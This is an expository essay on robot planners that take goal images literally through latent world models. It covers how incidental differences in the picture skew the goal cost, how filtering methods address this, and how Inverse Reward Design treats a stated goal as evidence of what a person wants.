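# Goal Images as Evidence of What a Person Wants

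## What a goal image is and how a planner follows it literally

A goal image is a picture of a finished scene that a person gives to a robot, or to a planning program in a simulator, to show what it should bring about. Someone who likes the table laid a particular way can lay it once and give the robot a photograph of it. The robot then looks for actions that would make its camera view match the photograph.

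A picture is one of several ways to state such a task. *Rearrangement* (Batra, Chang and colleagues, 2020) proposed a standard test for robots that have to bring a physical environment into a specified state, and listed the ways of specifying it: coordinates for each object, an image, a sentence, a set of logical conditions such as "the plate is on the table", or letting the robot explore the finished room before anyone disturbs it. An image takes almost no effort to capture and records a good deal of spatial detail. There is some evidence that this detail helps: in the closed-loop tests of *Goal Images Are Control Targets* (2026), robots given a picture of the goal did better than robots given only text, both on single tasks and on chains of up to five.

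The same detail causes difficulty because a photograph records whatever was in front of the lens, including things the photographer never noticed. *RoboCat* (2023), which describes a robot-arm agent that took its tasks as images, points out that goal images contain much that may have nothing to do with the behaviour wanted, such as the lighting or the positions of other objects. A planner can take the image literally, as the target itself, and count every difference from it as unfinished work. Or it can treat the image as noisy evidence about which changes the person wants.

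### From a picture to a plan

To choose between actions, a robot needs a way to predict their results. Many recent systems use a world model, a neural network that has learned from recordings to predict how a scene will change if the robot takes given actions. Predicting complete images takes a lot of computation, so these models usually predict embeddings instead. An embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network called an encoder produces from an image.

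Zhou, Pan and colleagues (2024), in *DINO-WM*, built one of the models that later work copies. For the encoder they took DINOv2, a network that other researchers had already trained on a large stock of images. It cuts an image into a grid of 14 by 14 patches and describes each patch with 384 numbers. Their world model learned to predict the next grid from the last few grids and the agent's actions, using recordings in which nobody had marked a task or scored an outcome. The task enters only afterwards, as a goal image, and the planning loop then runs like this:

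1. The encoder turns the current image $o_0$ and the goal image $o_g$ into embeddings $z_0$ and $z_g$.
2. The planner draws a batch of candidate action sequences at random, each $T$ steps long, from a bell-shaped distribution.
3. For each candidate, the world model predicts the embedding after the first action, then feeds that prediction back in to get the next one, and so on up to $\hat{z}_T$.
4. The planner computes the goal cost of each candidate, which is the distance between $\hat{z}_T$ and $z_g$.
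5. It keeps the candidates with the lowest cost, shifts and narrows the distribution to fit them, and draws a new batch. After a fixed number of rounds it settles on a plan.
6. The robot executes the first action or the first few, takes a new picture, and starts again from step 1.

Engineers call the search in steps 2 to 5 the cross-entropy method, and they call acting briefly and then replanning model predictive control. Replanning matters because the world model's errors build up over a long prediction. Zhou and colleagues tested this in a simulated task where the agent had to pass through a door into a second room. The agent succeeded 74% of the time when it carried out its whole plan without checking its surroundings, and 96% of the time when it stopped to observe them and plan again.

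The goal cost is usually a mean squared error. Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026), in *Learning Latent Goal Costs for Visual World-Model Planning with an Expanding Curriculum*, write it out as

$$c(z, z_g) = \frac{1}{ND} \sum_{i=1}^{N} \sum_{j=1}^{D} \left(z_{ij} - z_{g,ij}\right)^2$$

where $i$ runs over the patches and $j$ over the numbers, or channels, that describe each patch. Their encoder produces $N = 256$ patches with $D = 1280$ channels each, so the cost averages 327,680 squared differences into a single figure. Each of them has the same weight. Nothing in the formula separates a patch of mug from a patch of wall, and there is no term for what the person had in mind.

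*Aim Short to Reach Far* (Liu, Fang et al., 2026) describes this recipe as a common way to turn a pretrained world model into a goal-pursuing controller, and the number of systems that use it has grown quickly. *V-JEPA 2* (2025) applied it to physical robots. It trained a world model on under 62 hours of video of a table-top arm, then ran it on two arms in laboratories that were not in the training data. The arms picked up and placed a cup in 80% of trials and a box in 65%. Each trial needed three goal images: the object in the gripper, the object near its destination, and the object in place. *RoboJEPA* (2026) keeps the same frozen encoder but trains the predictor on a far larger mixture of robot recordings. *LaLa-World* (2026) describes the candidate actions to its world model in words, but still scores the outcome by squared distance to the encoded goal. LeWorldModel (LeWM; Maes et al.,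 2026) trains the encoder and predictor together and has become a frequent test bed.

The distance measure varies a little between planners. *V-JEPA 2* adds up absolute differences, while most others add up squared differences, and *Latent World Models with Monotone Planning Costs for Image-Goal Navigation* (2026) uses the angle between two embeddings. All of these planners still give the best score to the predicted scene whose embedding is closest to that of the whole goal image.

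### A mug, a newspaper, a vase and a lamp

Suppose a robot stands in front of a kitchen counter. A mug, a newspaper and a vase are on the counter, and a lamp is off. A person gives the robot a photograph of the same counter. In the photograph, the mug is on the shelf, the newspaper is gone, the vase is 10 cm further to the left, and the lamp is on. The person wanted the robot to put the mug on the shelf and had no other change in mind.

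A difference is anything that is not the same in the current scene and the goal image, so this photograph contains at least four. The mug's new place is a wanted change, meaning a difference the person used the image to ask for. The missing newspaper and the shifted vase are incidental differences, meaning differences in objects or their places that the person did not mean to ask for. Moving the vase 10 cm probably won't bother anyone, but removing the newspaper may be unwelcome if somebody has not finished reading it.

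The lamp mostly makes the kitchen in the photograph brighter. A difference in light, camera position or image quality is an appearance difference, and a robot usually can't change those. If the photograph were brighter because of the sun or a longer exposure, the mismatch would count equally against every plan and would not affect the choice between them. But the robot can remove this difference by switching on the lamp, and a literal planner has a reason to do so.

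A side effect is a change the agent causes on the way to the goal that was not part of the task, whether or not the image shows it. For example, the arm might knock a glass off the counter as it reaches for the mug. The literal reading offers some protection against this, because the photograph shows the glass in its original place, and a broken glass adds to the difference the planner tries to minimize. The amount of protection depends on how many patches the glass fills, and it doesn't extend to anything outside the frame, such as a puddle on the floor below the camera's view.

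In Batra and colleagues' definitions, a task has a set of acceptable end states, $S^*$, and a goal image shows one member of that set. In the kitchen, $S^*$ contains every arrangement in which the mug is on the shelf and nothing else is worse as a result. This includes arrangements with the newspaper present, the vase where it is and the lamp off, as well as ones in which the vase has moved a little. The photograph presumably shows a member of the set too, since the person was content to hand it over, although a person still reading the newspaper might dispute that. The literal reading goes wrong by shrinking the set to the one arrangement in the picture.

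### Why the lamp can beat the mug

Given enough time, a good enough world model and a capable robot, a planner would put away the mug, remove the newspaper, shift the vase and switch on the lamp, because the cost reaches its minimum only when all four are done. A planner with a short horizon has to choose which of these to do, and the goal cost may lead it to choose badly.

Invented numbers can illustrate this. The total difference between two images is the squared difference within each patch, averaged over its channels, then summed over the 256 patches. (Dividing this total by 256 gives the goal cost above and doesn't change the order of the options.) Moving the mug creates a squared difference of 1.0 in each of 8 patches, some where the mug is now and some where it should be, for a total of 8. Switching on the lamp creates a squared difference of only 0.05 per patch, but in every patch,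 for a total of 12.8. For simplicity, this example ignores the newspaper and the vase and assumes that the two contributions add.

| What the robot does | Remaining total | Goal cost |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 20.8 | 0.081 |
| Moves the mug | 12.8 | 0.050 |
| Switches on the lamp | 8.0 | 0.031 |
| Both | 0 | 0 |

If the robot can make only one of the two changes before its planning horizon ends, switching on the lamp lowers the cost more, so the planner favors it over the mug, the only change the person wanted. With these figures, this happens whenever the lamp alters the average patch by more than 8/256, or about 0.03, a small fraction of how much the mug alters the patches it touches.

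Absolute differences, which *V-JEPA 2* uses, would make this example worse, because squaring shrinks small differences relative to large ones. If the lamp shifts every channel equally, a squared difference of 0.05 corresponds to an absolute difference of about 0.22, or roughly 57 over 256 patches, against 8 for the mug. An encoder that ignored lighting would remove the lamp from the sum, but the newspaper would stay, and an open newspaper covers more of the picture than a mug.

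Real encoders show this kind of imbalance, although the best measurements concern the robot's own arm, not a lamp. Sakib, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Long-Horizon Planning with Latent World Models via Graph Anchors*, used nine simulated tasks in which a robot arm has to move an object. They placed the arm and the object independently and measured how much each kind of error added to the goal cost. Putting the hand 5 cm out of place added between 2.6 and 14 times as much as leaving the object just far enough from its target to fail the task. Patches showing the robot filled about half the image but accounted for 72 to 79% of the squared distance. Most of the goal cost therefore came from something incidental, since the purpose of these tasks is to move the object, not to put the hand in a particular spot.

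Two further results from the same work suggest that the fault lies in the distance the planner minimises rather than in the world model's predictions. A linear readout could locate the object from the same embeddings, so the information was there, but the distance gave it too little weight. And the planner still solved none of 72 episodes when the exact simulator replaced the world model's predictions.

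The invented figure of 8 for the mug may be too high, because the embedding might not register the mug at all. In *Keeping JEPA World Models Plannable When Little of the Frame Moves*, Strohm, Wagner and colleagues (2026) tested LeWM on a simulated pushing task they built with several small objects. It solved 3 of 1,200 trials, whereas the same kind of model solved 98% on a standard task with one large block. Actions changed so little of the picture that the encoder could predict well in training without representing the objects or the pusher, so the planner's goal cost was almost flat. Success rose to about 35% when the researchers added a training objective that forced the embeddings to retain enough information to recover the action. Making more of the frame respond to actions also helped, but enlarging the objects did not.

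### Reaching the picture is a separate problem

Much of the current research on goal costs tries to fix a different weakness that is easily confused with this one. A scene can look very much like the goal and still be a long way from it. Mylonas and Spyropoulos give the example of a ball close to its goal but on the wrong side of a wall. The ball has to go round through the doorway, and on the way the scene may look less like the goal image. Their planner succeeded in 54% of cases with the plain cost, and in 98% after they fitted a small correction that learned from past attempts which views tend to come later on a successful route.

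Liu and colleagues prove that the problem can arise even when every prediction is exact and every search finds the best available plan. Their example places the agent on the curve $(s, s^2)$ with its goal at $s = 2$, so the squared distance to the goal is

$$D(s) = (s-2)^2 + (s^2-4)^2$$

Each action moves the agent forward by at most 1/8, and the planner looks five actions ahead. At $s = -1$ the distance is 18. The furthest point within reach is $s = -0.375$, where the distance is about 20.5. Every forward plan scores worse than standing still, so the agent stands still each time it replans. The agent could have reached a goal further along the same curve through a series of nearby targets, which is the proposed remedy.

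These repairs make a planner better at reaching the state in the picture, but they don't address whether the person wanted everything in it. If anything, a planner that gets stuck less often will reproduce more of the incidental differences. For example, a kitchen robot with an excellent goal cost of this kind would also make the newspaper match the picture.

The usual experiments are unlikely to reveal this because of how they choose goal images. *Decision-Metric Alignment in Latent World Models* (2026) takes each goal image from the same recording as the starting image, a fixed number of steps later, which guarantees that some sequence of actions leads to it. Its authors note that in practice the image would more likely come from a human demonstration or a system that generates intermediate goals. Zhou and colleagues sample a goal state in the simulator and ask the agent to reach it. Under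 these conditions the literal reading is close to correct, because the camera has not moved and, where success means reaching the sampled state, no person supplied the image while wanting only part of what it shows.

### What a picture leaves out

Besides containing too much information, a goal image can contain too little, as Batra and colleagues point out. If an object does not appear in the image, there may be many acceptable places for it out of view, and the image does not distinguish between them. An image is also a poor way to specify that one object should be inside another.

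The newspaper illustrates the first point. Even if the person did want it gone, the photograph shows only a bare patch of counter. Putting the newspaper in the recycling bin, in a drawer or on the floor would produce the same picture, and so the same goal cost. The mug illustrates the second. A clean mug and a mug with an inch of cold coffee in it look alike on the shelf when seen from the front, so a planner that follows the image literally doesn't distinguish between them and may shelve the mug with the coffee still in it.

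Batra and colleagues suggest giving the robot a sequence of images instead of one, with camera positions chosen to show whatever a single image would leave unclear. For robots that learn the goal by exploring the finished room, they suggest also allowing exploration of rooms that are not in the goal state, so that the robots can tell important attributes from unimportant ones. Both suggestions give the robot more evidence, but they assume that somebody knows in advance what is unclear. A robot with only one photograph needs some way to weigh the several wishes that fit it.

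Three terms from statistics and decision theory describe that weighing. A reward is a number that measures how good an outcome is according to the person the agent works for, so different wishes give different rewards. A prior is the set of probabilities the agent assigns to the person's possible wishes before it sees the image. For instance, it might assign a higher probability to wanting a mug put away than to wanting a vase moved 10 cm. A posterior is the set of probabilities the agent has after it sees the image and updates the prior based on how likely a person with each wish would have been to supply that image. A planner that simply minimises the goal cost behaves as if it were certain that the person wants the kitchen to match the photograph in every patch.

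## Ignoring a difference and knowing whether someone wants it

An obvious way to fix a planner that weighs every patch of the photograph equally is to make it ignore the wall, the shadows and anything else irrelevant to the task. Several research groups have built such planners, which cope much better with clutter and changed backgrounds. But "irrelevant to the task" can mean two things. A difference can be irrelevant to control or to a benchmark's success test, meaning that the agent can predict the results of its actions or pass the test without tracking it. It can also be irrelevant to the person, meaning that they don't care whether anyone makes that change.

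Suppose two people with identical kitchens give their robots the same photograph as a goal. One has finished the newspaper and wants it gone, and the other is halfway through it. The robots, the recordings they learned from and the test of success are the same in both kitchens. A method that determines what is relevant from these alone will treat the newspaper the same way in both kitchens, so it will be wrong in one. To do better, it needs information that differs between the two people, such as what they said or chose to show. Only some of the methods below have such information.

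### Merging states that behave alike

The most general approach keeps only the differences that affect what happens when the agent acts. Toso, Shadunts and colleagues (2026), in *JEPA-Bisim*, started from a weakness of DINO-WM, the planner that Zhou and colleagues built. When they changed the background of a maze, it began to miss goals, although the maze and the agent moved as before. Their remedy uses bisimulation, an older idea that treats two states as equivalent if they earn similar rewards and lead to similar futures. As a distance between two embeddings $z$ and $z'$, it is

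$$d_\pi(z, z') = \left|r_\pi(z) - r_\pi(z')\right| + \gamma\, W_1\!\left(P_\pi(\cdot \mid z),\, P_\pi(\cdot \mid z')\right)$$

Here $\pi$ is the rule the agent followed in the recordings, $r_\pi$ is the agent's average reward in a state, and $P_\pi$ gives the probabilities of the next state. $W_1$ measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are, and $\gamma$ is a number between 0 and 1 that discounts the future.

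Only the reward term in this formula could reflect what anyone wants. Toso and colleagues drop it because they train on recordings without rewards and want to reuse the model for goals that nobody has chosen yet. The formula then compares states only by their dynamics. Their encoder shrinks each DINOv2 patch from 384 numbers to 32, and training pushes the distance between two shrunken states towards $\gamma$ times the distance between the states that the model predicts will follow them.

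A useless encoder that maps every state to the same point would satisfy this rule perfectly, because all the distances would be zero. Toso and colleagues therefore add a training term that keeps the embeddings spread out. They apply it selectively, because they found that the direction in which pretrained embeddings vary most mainly records background and layout. So what counts as relevant depends mainly on the recordings, and partly on an assumption about which part of the variation is background.

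The method makes the model much less sensitive to irrelevant visual changes. In PointMaze, where the agent travels through a maze to a goal, DINO-WM reached 80% of goals against the familiar background but only 48% in front of a strong colour gradient. The new model reached 78% in both cases. Varying the background in 40% of DINO-WM's training data helped with mild changes, but success still fell by 22% in front of that gradient, which the training had not covered. In PushT, where the agent pushes a T-shaped block into position, both models had only 1,000 training samples. Adding moving distractors cut DINO-WM's success from 48% to 12%, and the new model's from 36% to 30%. Each figure comes from 50 episodes, so differences of a few points mean little, but most of the differences here are much larger.

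This would help a kitchen robot with glare on the wall. The newspaper is harder, because a robot arm can pick it up. If the recordings show an arm moving papers, a model trained this way should retain the newspaper's position, because it affects what the arm's actions do. The planner then removes the newspaper to match the photograph, as it did before. If nobody touches a newspaper in any recording, the model may merge the states with and without one. In both cases the outcome depends on what the recordings contain, not on whether the person has finished reading.

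### Drawing or naming what counts

A person can also indicate what matters. An earlier paper, *RT-Sketch* (Sundaresan, Vuong and colleagues, 2024), shows how much this can help. It replaced the goal photograph with a line drawing. The robot runs a policy, a network that turns the goal and recent camera images directly into actions, rather than planning with a world model. The policy learned by imitating about 80,000 trajectories in which people had steered the robot by remote control. Drawing a sketch for each trajectory would have taken too long, so the researchers drew 500, trained a network to convert photographs into similar sketches, and used it to produce the rest. They compared the policy with an otherwise identical one that took goal photographs, testing both on six skills, including moving one object near another, standing a can upright and opening a drawer.

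On uncluttered counters, the two policies did about equally well. Both put cans in the right place but mostly failed to turn them upright. The researchers then repeated 15 of the "move near" trials with five to nine extra objects on the counter. People who watched videos of the results rated the sketch policy 1.63 times as high as the other policy for spatial alignment (how well the objects' positions matched the goal) and 1.5 times as high for semantic alignment (whether the robot had done the right task).

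The image-conditioned policy often picked up the wrong object, put it down and picked it up again. In one trial it took a blue can when it should have moved a blue bag of crisps. It also kept retrying to match the photograph exactly, which can knock objects off the table or undo finished work. This retrying occurred in 67% of the cluttered trials, against 13% for the sketch policy. Even without clutter, it occurred in 40% of the trials where the task was to knock a can over.

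The goal photographs came from a catalogue the researchers had recorded earlier, so the extra objects, like the newspaper, were presumably on the counter but missing from the picture. But the failures don't look like an attempt to clear the counter. Sundaresan and colleagues attribute them to unfamiliar scenes and excessive attention to pixel-level detail, which fits the repeated picking up and putting down.

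A person drawing a sketch decides what is relevant by leaving things out. These omissions are information about the person, and they could differ between the two kitchens. But the sketches used in training could omit irrelevant details, so a blank patch of counter may mean either that the newspaper should go or that the person didn't think it worth drawing. Someone who wanted the newspaper gone would have no clear way to draw that.

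Later work lets the person keep the photograph and add a few words, and tests more directly whether the result depends on what they indicate. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2026) describe ConfigWM in *World Models with Configurable Perception*. Its encoder takes an image and a short text query such as "red ball". To train it, they took recordings of three simulated tasks and pasted in up to eight recoloured copies of the target object, each moving along a path taken from another recording. Given a cluttered frame and a query, the encoder learned to predict the embedding of the same frame without the copies that the query didn't name. The planner then minimises the usual squared distance between embeddings produced with the same query.

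They ran each planner with the same number of distractors as it had in training. In PushT, a single distractor cut LeWM's success rate from 81% to 4%, no better than acting at random. ConfigWM started lower, at 49%, but still succeeded in 36% of trials with eight distractors. In the simplest task, steering a ball between two rooms, ConfigWM reached 94% with eight distractors, compared with 41% for LeWM. Its 68% in a task with a robot arm and a cube is less impressive, since random actions succeed 53% of the time.

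Shen and colleagues also kept the scene, the goal and the model fixed and replaced the query with one that named another object in the scene. Average success across the three tasks fell from 67.8% to 31.6%, close to the 29.1% of a random policy, so the words control what the planner pursues.

Whoever writes the query can therefore tell the two kitchens apart, for instance by asking for "mug" in one and "mug and newspaper" in the other, though the experiments used only colour words and one target per query. But it was the researchers, not the person, who decided that everything unnamed is irrelevant. They built that rule into the training targets, with exceptions for things the task needs, such as the goal region and the disc that pushes the block. If someone types only "mug" because they assume the photograph makes the rest obvious, the newspaper stays where it is, because ConfigWM treats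 the query as a complete list of what they want rather than as further evidence about it.

To extend the training to real footage, Shen and colleagues needed examples of irrelevant objects but had no simulator to supply them. They gave a vision-language model the image and the task description, prompted it for plausible objects that had nothing to do with the task, and used an image editor to insert them. In that version, the vision-language model's guess determined which objects were treated as irrelevant during training.

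### Learning what counts from success

A third group of methods uses information about which attempts succeeded. The correction that Mylonas and Spyropoulos fitted to the goal cost is one of them. It is an adapter, a small network that transforms the predicted embedding and the goal embedding before the planner compares them, while the encoder and the world model stay as they were. It learns from pairs of frames taken from the same successful attempt, an earlier one $e$ and a later one $l$, by minimising

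$$\max\{0,\; m + c_\theta(l, g) - c_\theta(e, g)\}$$

where $c_\theta$ is the adapted goal cost, $g$ is the goal and $m$ is a margin. The loss reaches zero once the later frame scores better than the earlier one by at least $m$. Training begins with starting positions close to the goal, where the plain cost works well, and moves outwards. Besides the large gain in the room with a wall, the adapter raised success in PointMaze from 82% to 96%. It also carried over to rooms with the wall and doorway in new places. There the adapted cost put pairs of positions in the right order of travelling distance 85.8% of the time, against 71.9% for the plain cost.

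What counts as relevant here depends on a success signal and on the order of events. With one ball in a maze, people are unlikely to dispute what success means, but in a kitchen somebody has to say which attempts succeeded. Suppose all the successful attempts end with a bare counter because whoever tidied it always cleared the papers too. A missing newspaper then helps distinguish later frames from earlier ones, and the adapter will probably learn to favour it. If the person instead supplied the signal for each attempt, the adapter could learn something about their wishes, but that knowledge would have come from the person.

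Hara and Suzuki (2026), in *Supervise What Decides Success*, found that world models often encode the positions that determine success too coarsely. In a task called stack, a trial succeeds if the cube ends within 4 cm of its position in the goal state and the robot's hand within 2 cm of its own, but the hand position read out of LeWM's embedding was typically off by 3.2 cm. They added a training loss that penalises errors in reading out whichever quantities are used in the benchmark's success criterion, and discarded the readout after training. With the hand as a target, the error in the hand position fell to 0.14 cm. The planner still minimises the same distance between embeddings.

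The best version for each of four manipulation tasks raised success by 3 to 5 percentage points in paired tests on 2,000 trials. The researchers trained most versions only once, and the gain on the stack task varied from 1.35 to 11.35 points across five models trained with different weights and random seeds. Adding quantities that the criterion doesn't mention made no significant difference.

Hara and Suzuki present it as an advantage that the criterion, rather than the designer, determines what the model has to retain. But someone has to write the criterion, and for stack and a second task they wrote it themselves before running the experiments. They chose a tolerance of 2 cm for the hand because at 4 cm many trials already counted as successes at the start. Another task, cube, uses an existing criterion that covers only the block. The hand's final position therefore matters in stack but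 not in cube, although a person who wants a cube moved presumably doesn't care where the hand stops in either task.

The results for stack show how much this can matter. In 980 of the 2,000 trials, the cube was already close enough to its goal, and only the hand had to move. The table gives the percentage-point change in success for each choice of what the model had to retain.

| Quantity added to training | All trials | Only the hand had to move | The cube had to move |
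|---|---|---|---|
| Hand position | −1.30 | +5.92 | −8.24 |
| Cube position | −0.40 | −7.86 | +6.76 |
| Both | +5.05 | +9.08 | +1.18 |

Training on both positions does clearly best on the benchmark's test, and training on the cube alone achieves nothing. Yet nearly all of the gain from training on both positions comes from trials in which the cube was already in place. For someone who wants cubes moved, the version trained on the cube alone looks like the best of the three. Even the last column doesn't purely measure what such a person wants, because those trials also required the hand to finish in the right spot. The benchmark's designers and this imagined user disagree about what matters, and a training loss aligned with the benchmark reflects the designers' view.

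### What happens to the vase

A filter that leaves the vase out of the goal cost stops the planner from moving it 10 cm to the left to match the photograph. But then nothing penalizes the planner for knocking the vase over.

Adjusting the weight given to the vase doesn't solve this, as some invented figures show. Suppose the vase adds 4 to the total difference from the photograph if it stays where it is, 0 if it moves 10 cm to the left, and 7 if it falls over. A filter can multiply these numbers by any weight from 0 to 1.

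| What happens to the vase | Full weight | One-tenth weight | Left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| It stays where it is | 4 | 0.4 | 0 |
| It moves to match the photograph | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| It falls over | 7 | 0.7 | 0 |

At every weight above zero, moving the vase to its photographed position scores better than leaving it alone. At zero, all three outcomes tie, and anything else in the cost can break the tie. If the quickest path to the shelf runs through the vase and brings the mug a few millimetres closer to its goal within the planning horizon, the planner takes it. No weight ranks leaving the vase alone first, because the weight only scales the vase's distance from the photographed position. To favour leaving it alone, the cost would have to measure the vase's distance from its current position.

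The filter's place in the system also matters. Mylonas and Spyropoulos apply their adapter only to the scoring, so the world model still uses the full embeddings and could in principle predict the vase falling. A designer could add a separate penalty that uses this prediction. ConfigWM and the model of Toso and colleagues filter the state before the world model predicts anything. If this filtering removes the vase, no later penalty based on that state can take the vase into account.

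The bisimulation approach provides a partial answer. A vase that blocks the arm changes what the arm's actions do, so a model trained on recordings of such collisions should retain the vase. But the goal cost then includes the vase again, so the planner moves it 10 cm to the left.

The main experiments on these filters provide little evidence about this problem because the agent can't disturb the distractors. In PointMaze, the distractors are coloured dots that drift through the maze without touching the agent. Those used with ConfigWM exist only in the images. Both designs make sense for measuring distraction, since the underlying task stays the same, but they guarantee that ignoring an object never does harm.

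An older method comes closer. *Goal-Aware Prediction* (Nair, Savarese and Finn, 2020) trained a model to predict the difference between the future scene and the goal image, instead of the future scene itself. An object that looks the same in both largely drops out, leaving more of the model's capacity for the rest. The model treats whatever differs from the goal image as relevant, which builds the literal reading into the world model. In simulated tasks with a robot arm, three blocks and a door, the method raised success by 10 to 20 percentage points over the alternatives in three of four tasks. But in one example where the arm hit blocks that had no part in the task, the goal-aware model didn't represent the collision at all, while an ordinary model predicted the blocks' motion.

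They also give a theoretical reason to accept such errors. Let $c_i$ be the true cost of plan $i$, $\hat{c}_i$ its predicted cost and $c_1$ the true cost of the best plan. A planner that picks the lowest predicted cost will end up within $\varepsilon$ of the best plan if two conditions hold. The prediction for the best plan must be off by less than $\varepsilon$, and for every plan that is worse than the best by more than $\varepsilon$,

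$$|c_i - \hat{c}_i| < (c_i - c_1) - \varepsilon$$

So the planner can tolerate larger errors on worse plans. This holds for any cost $c$ the designer chooses, even one that leaves out the vase. In that case, a plan that shelves the mug and smashes the vase can be among the best plans, and the conditions require only that the model predict the plan's effect on the mug.

### Why filter at all

The case for filters is still strong, because they can remove many false readings before the agent starts to reason about the person. Suppose the photograph and the present scene differ in ten ways, six of which are shadows, reflections and changes in brightness. If each difference may be wanted or not, there are $2^{10} = 1{,}024$ possible combinations. Removing those six differences leaves 16 combinations. An agent may be able to avoid listing every combination, but it still has to judge each difference,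 and a person answering its questions would rather not be asked about shadows. This kind of filter also requires no input from the person and can be used for every task. It may help the agent act on its conclusions too, because a planner that fails when the wallpaper changes won't put the mug on the shelf, even if it understands the request.

Some evidence suggests that filters can be selective. In the tests on real footage, Shen and colleagues measured how easily a simple classifier could find the inserted objects in the embeddings. Their training reduced the classifier's average precision, a score out of 100, by 17.9 points compared with the original encoders, while the score for regions that mattered to the task hardly changed.

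A difference is safe to discard if it wouldn't matter under any plausible account of what the person wants, even if the robot changed it by accident. Knowing whether the robot can control the difference isn't enough to decide this. Sunlight on the wall is clearly safe to discard, but the vase isn't, because almost everyone would mind if it were broken. The lamp is less clear, because most people who photograph a kitchen with the lamp on aren't asking for light, but someone setting up the room for the evening might be.

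If an encoder removes lighting so thoroughly that photographs with the lamp on and off receive the same embedding, that embedding is equally likely whether or not the person wants the lamp on, so the posterior for the lamp equals the prior. Leaving the lamp out of the goal cost is sensible because it stops the planner from prioritizing the lamp over the mug. But if the lamp is also left out of the evidence, the agent can never learn from the photograph that it was wrong about the lamp. A cautious design would therefore filter the goal cost but keep the original image for reasoning about what the person wants and the unfiltered prediction for checking side effects.

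Nair and colleagues already saw a limit of this kind in their own method. They expected it to do less well with changing light or moving distractors, because the model would still have to predict them, and thought a human would probably need to indicate which variations mattered for the goal. A human has to do this for the newspaper, because the robot can move it and some people would want it gone while others would not. A filter that discards only what is safe to discard therefore has to let it through.

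## The goal image as evidence: inferring which changes are wanted

The robot therefore still has to estimate how likely it is that the person wants the newspaper gone. The best-developed method for this kind of problem deals with written rewards rather than pictures. In *Inverse Reward Design*, Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues (2017) imagined an engineer called Alice who writes a reward for a robot and checks only that the robot behaves well where she tests it. They argued that the robot should treat the reward as evidence of what Alice wants, interpreted in light of the setting she wrote it for.

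Alice wants the robot to reach a target quickly and to keep off the grass where it can. She expects it to encounter only lawns and dirt paths, so her reward contains no penalty for lava. A robot that takes the reward literally may drive into lava if it later comes across some. But there was no lava where Alice tested the robot, so a reward with a huge penalty for lava would have led to the same behaviour there. The missing penalty isn't evidence that she is indifferent to lava, and a robot can infer this given where she tested it.

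### From a stated reward to a posterior

The method assumes that a designer is more likely to state a reward the more it leads to truly good behaviour in the setting she designed it for. To turn this into a formula, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues describe each route $\xi$ by a list of features $\phi(\xi)$, such as the number of steps on dirt and on grass. A reward is a list of weights $w$, one for each feature, and the value of a route is the weighted sum $w^\top \phi(\xi)$.

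Let $\tilde w$ be the weights Alice wrote, $w^*$ the weights that would express what she really wants, and $\tilde M$ the training environment. A robot that follows $\tilde w$ in $\tilde M$ will take routes with certain average features, $\tilde\phi$. The probability that Alice writes $\tilde w$ is then

$$P(\tilde w \mid w^*, \tilde M) = \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{*\top} \tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w^*)}$$

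This is an observation model, an assumption about how likely a person with given wishes is to supply a given piece of evidence. The stated weights matter only through the behaviour they produce, and the true weights score that behaviour. The number $\beta$ measures how good Alice is at designing rewards. At $\beta = 0$ she picks a reward at random, and as $\beta$ grows she more reliably picks one that produces the best behaviour.

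Bayes' rule turns the model round, from the probability of the evidence given the wish to the probability of the wish given the evidence:

$$P(w \mid \tilde w, \tilde M) \propto \frac{\exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top} \tilde\phi\right)}{\tilde Z(w)}\, P(w), \qquad \tilde Z(w) = \int \exp\left(\beta\, w^{\top} \tilde\phi_v\right) dv$$

Here $P(w)$ is the prior, $v$ runs over all the rewards Alice could have written, and $\tilde\phi_v$ is the average features that $v$ would produce.

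Without the normalising term $\tilde Z(w)$, the inference would favour any wish that assigns high values to everything. Suppose Alice could have written only two rewards, one leading to route A and the other to route B, and she wrote the one leading to A. One possible wish assigns 10 to both routes, and another assigns 2 to A and 0 to B. With $\beta = 1$ and no normalising term, the first wish would get $e^{8}$ (nearly 3,000) times as much support as the second. But someone who valued both routes equally would have chosen A only half the time, whereas someone with the second wish would have chosen it 88% of the time. Dividing by $\tilde Z$ accounts for this, and the evidence then favours the second wish by about 1.8 to 1.

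*Consistent Zero-Shot Imitation with Contrastive Goal Inference* (2025), which infers a person's goal from a demonstration, gives a similar explanation of its normalising term. The term measures how much reward the average route would earn under a goal, and a demonstration supports the goal if it earns more than that. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues draw a comparison with ordinary speech, where listeners consider what the speaker could have said instead. People who hear that some of the apples are red usually conclude that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so.

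The formula also shows why the robot should remain uncertain about lava. No route in the training environment crosses lava, so the lava feature is zero for every reward Alice could have written. The lava weight is multiplied by zero in both the numerator and $\tilde Z$, so it affects neither. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the posterior for the lava weight equals its prior.

This inference depends on modelling the environment as well as the reward. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) instead assumes that the stated reward is independent of the environment given the true reward, so facts about the environment don't change how an agent should interpret what the designer wrote.

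The main practical difficulty is computing $\tilde Z$, because each alternative reward requires solving a separate planning problem. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tried two approximations. One samples a limited number of alternative rewards. The other sums over possible routes instead of rewards, which amounts to inferring Alice's wishes as if she had demonstrated the behaviour $\beta$ times.

### The Lavaland experiment

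They tested the method on simulated grid maps called Lavaland. The training map was 70% dirt and 30% grass, and the test maps were 5% lava, 66.5% dirt and 28.5% grass. They measured the share of runs in which the robot entered a lava square.

In the simplest version, the robot had a separate feature for every type of terrain, including lava. In another, it had two sensors whose readings always matched during training. On the test map, lava looked like the target to one sensor and like grass to the other, so a robot relying on the first sensor would head for the lava.

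The harder versions gave the robot no lava feature. Each square produced a list of 50 numbers, drawn at random from a distribution that depended on the terrain. The stated reward was meant to give +1 for the target, +0.1 for dirt and −0.2 for grass. To implement it, the researchers either fitted a linear formula to the raw numbers from 1,000 sample squares, or trained a classifier to label squares as one of the three familiar terrains and attached the reward to the label. Lava then received whatever value the formula or classifier produced.

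Robots that inferred a posterior avoided lava much better than robots that took the stated reward literally. They did about as well when working from raw numbers as in the simpler versions. The classifier made the task much harder for every method, partly because it was fairly likely to label at least one lava square as the target.

The robot avoided lava because the researchers combined the posterior, which only leaves the value of lava open, with a planner that prepares for the worst plausible reward. No real designers took part in the experiment. The researchers drew the stated rewards at random in the simpler versions and chose them by hand in the harder ones, so the results don't show whether people's rewards fit the observation model.

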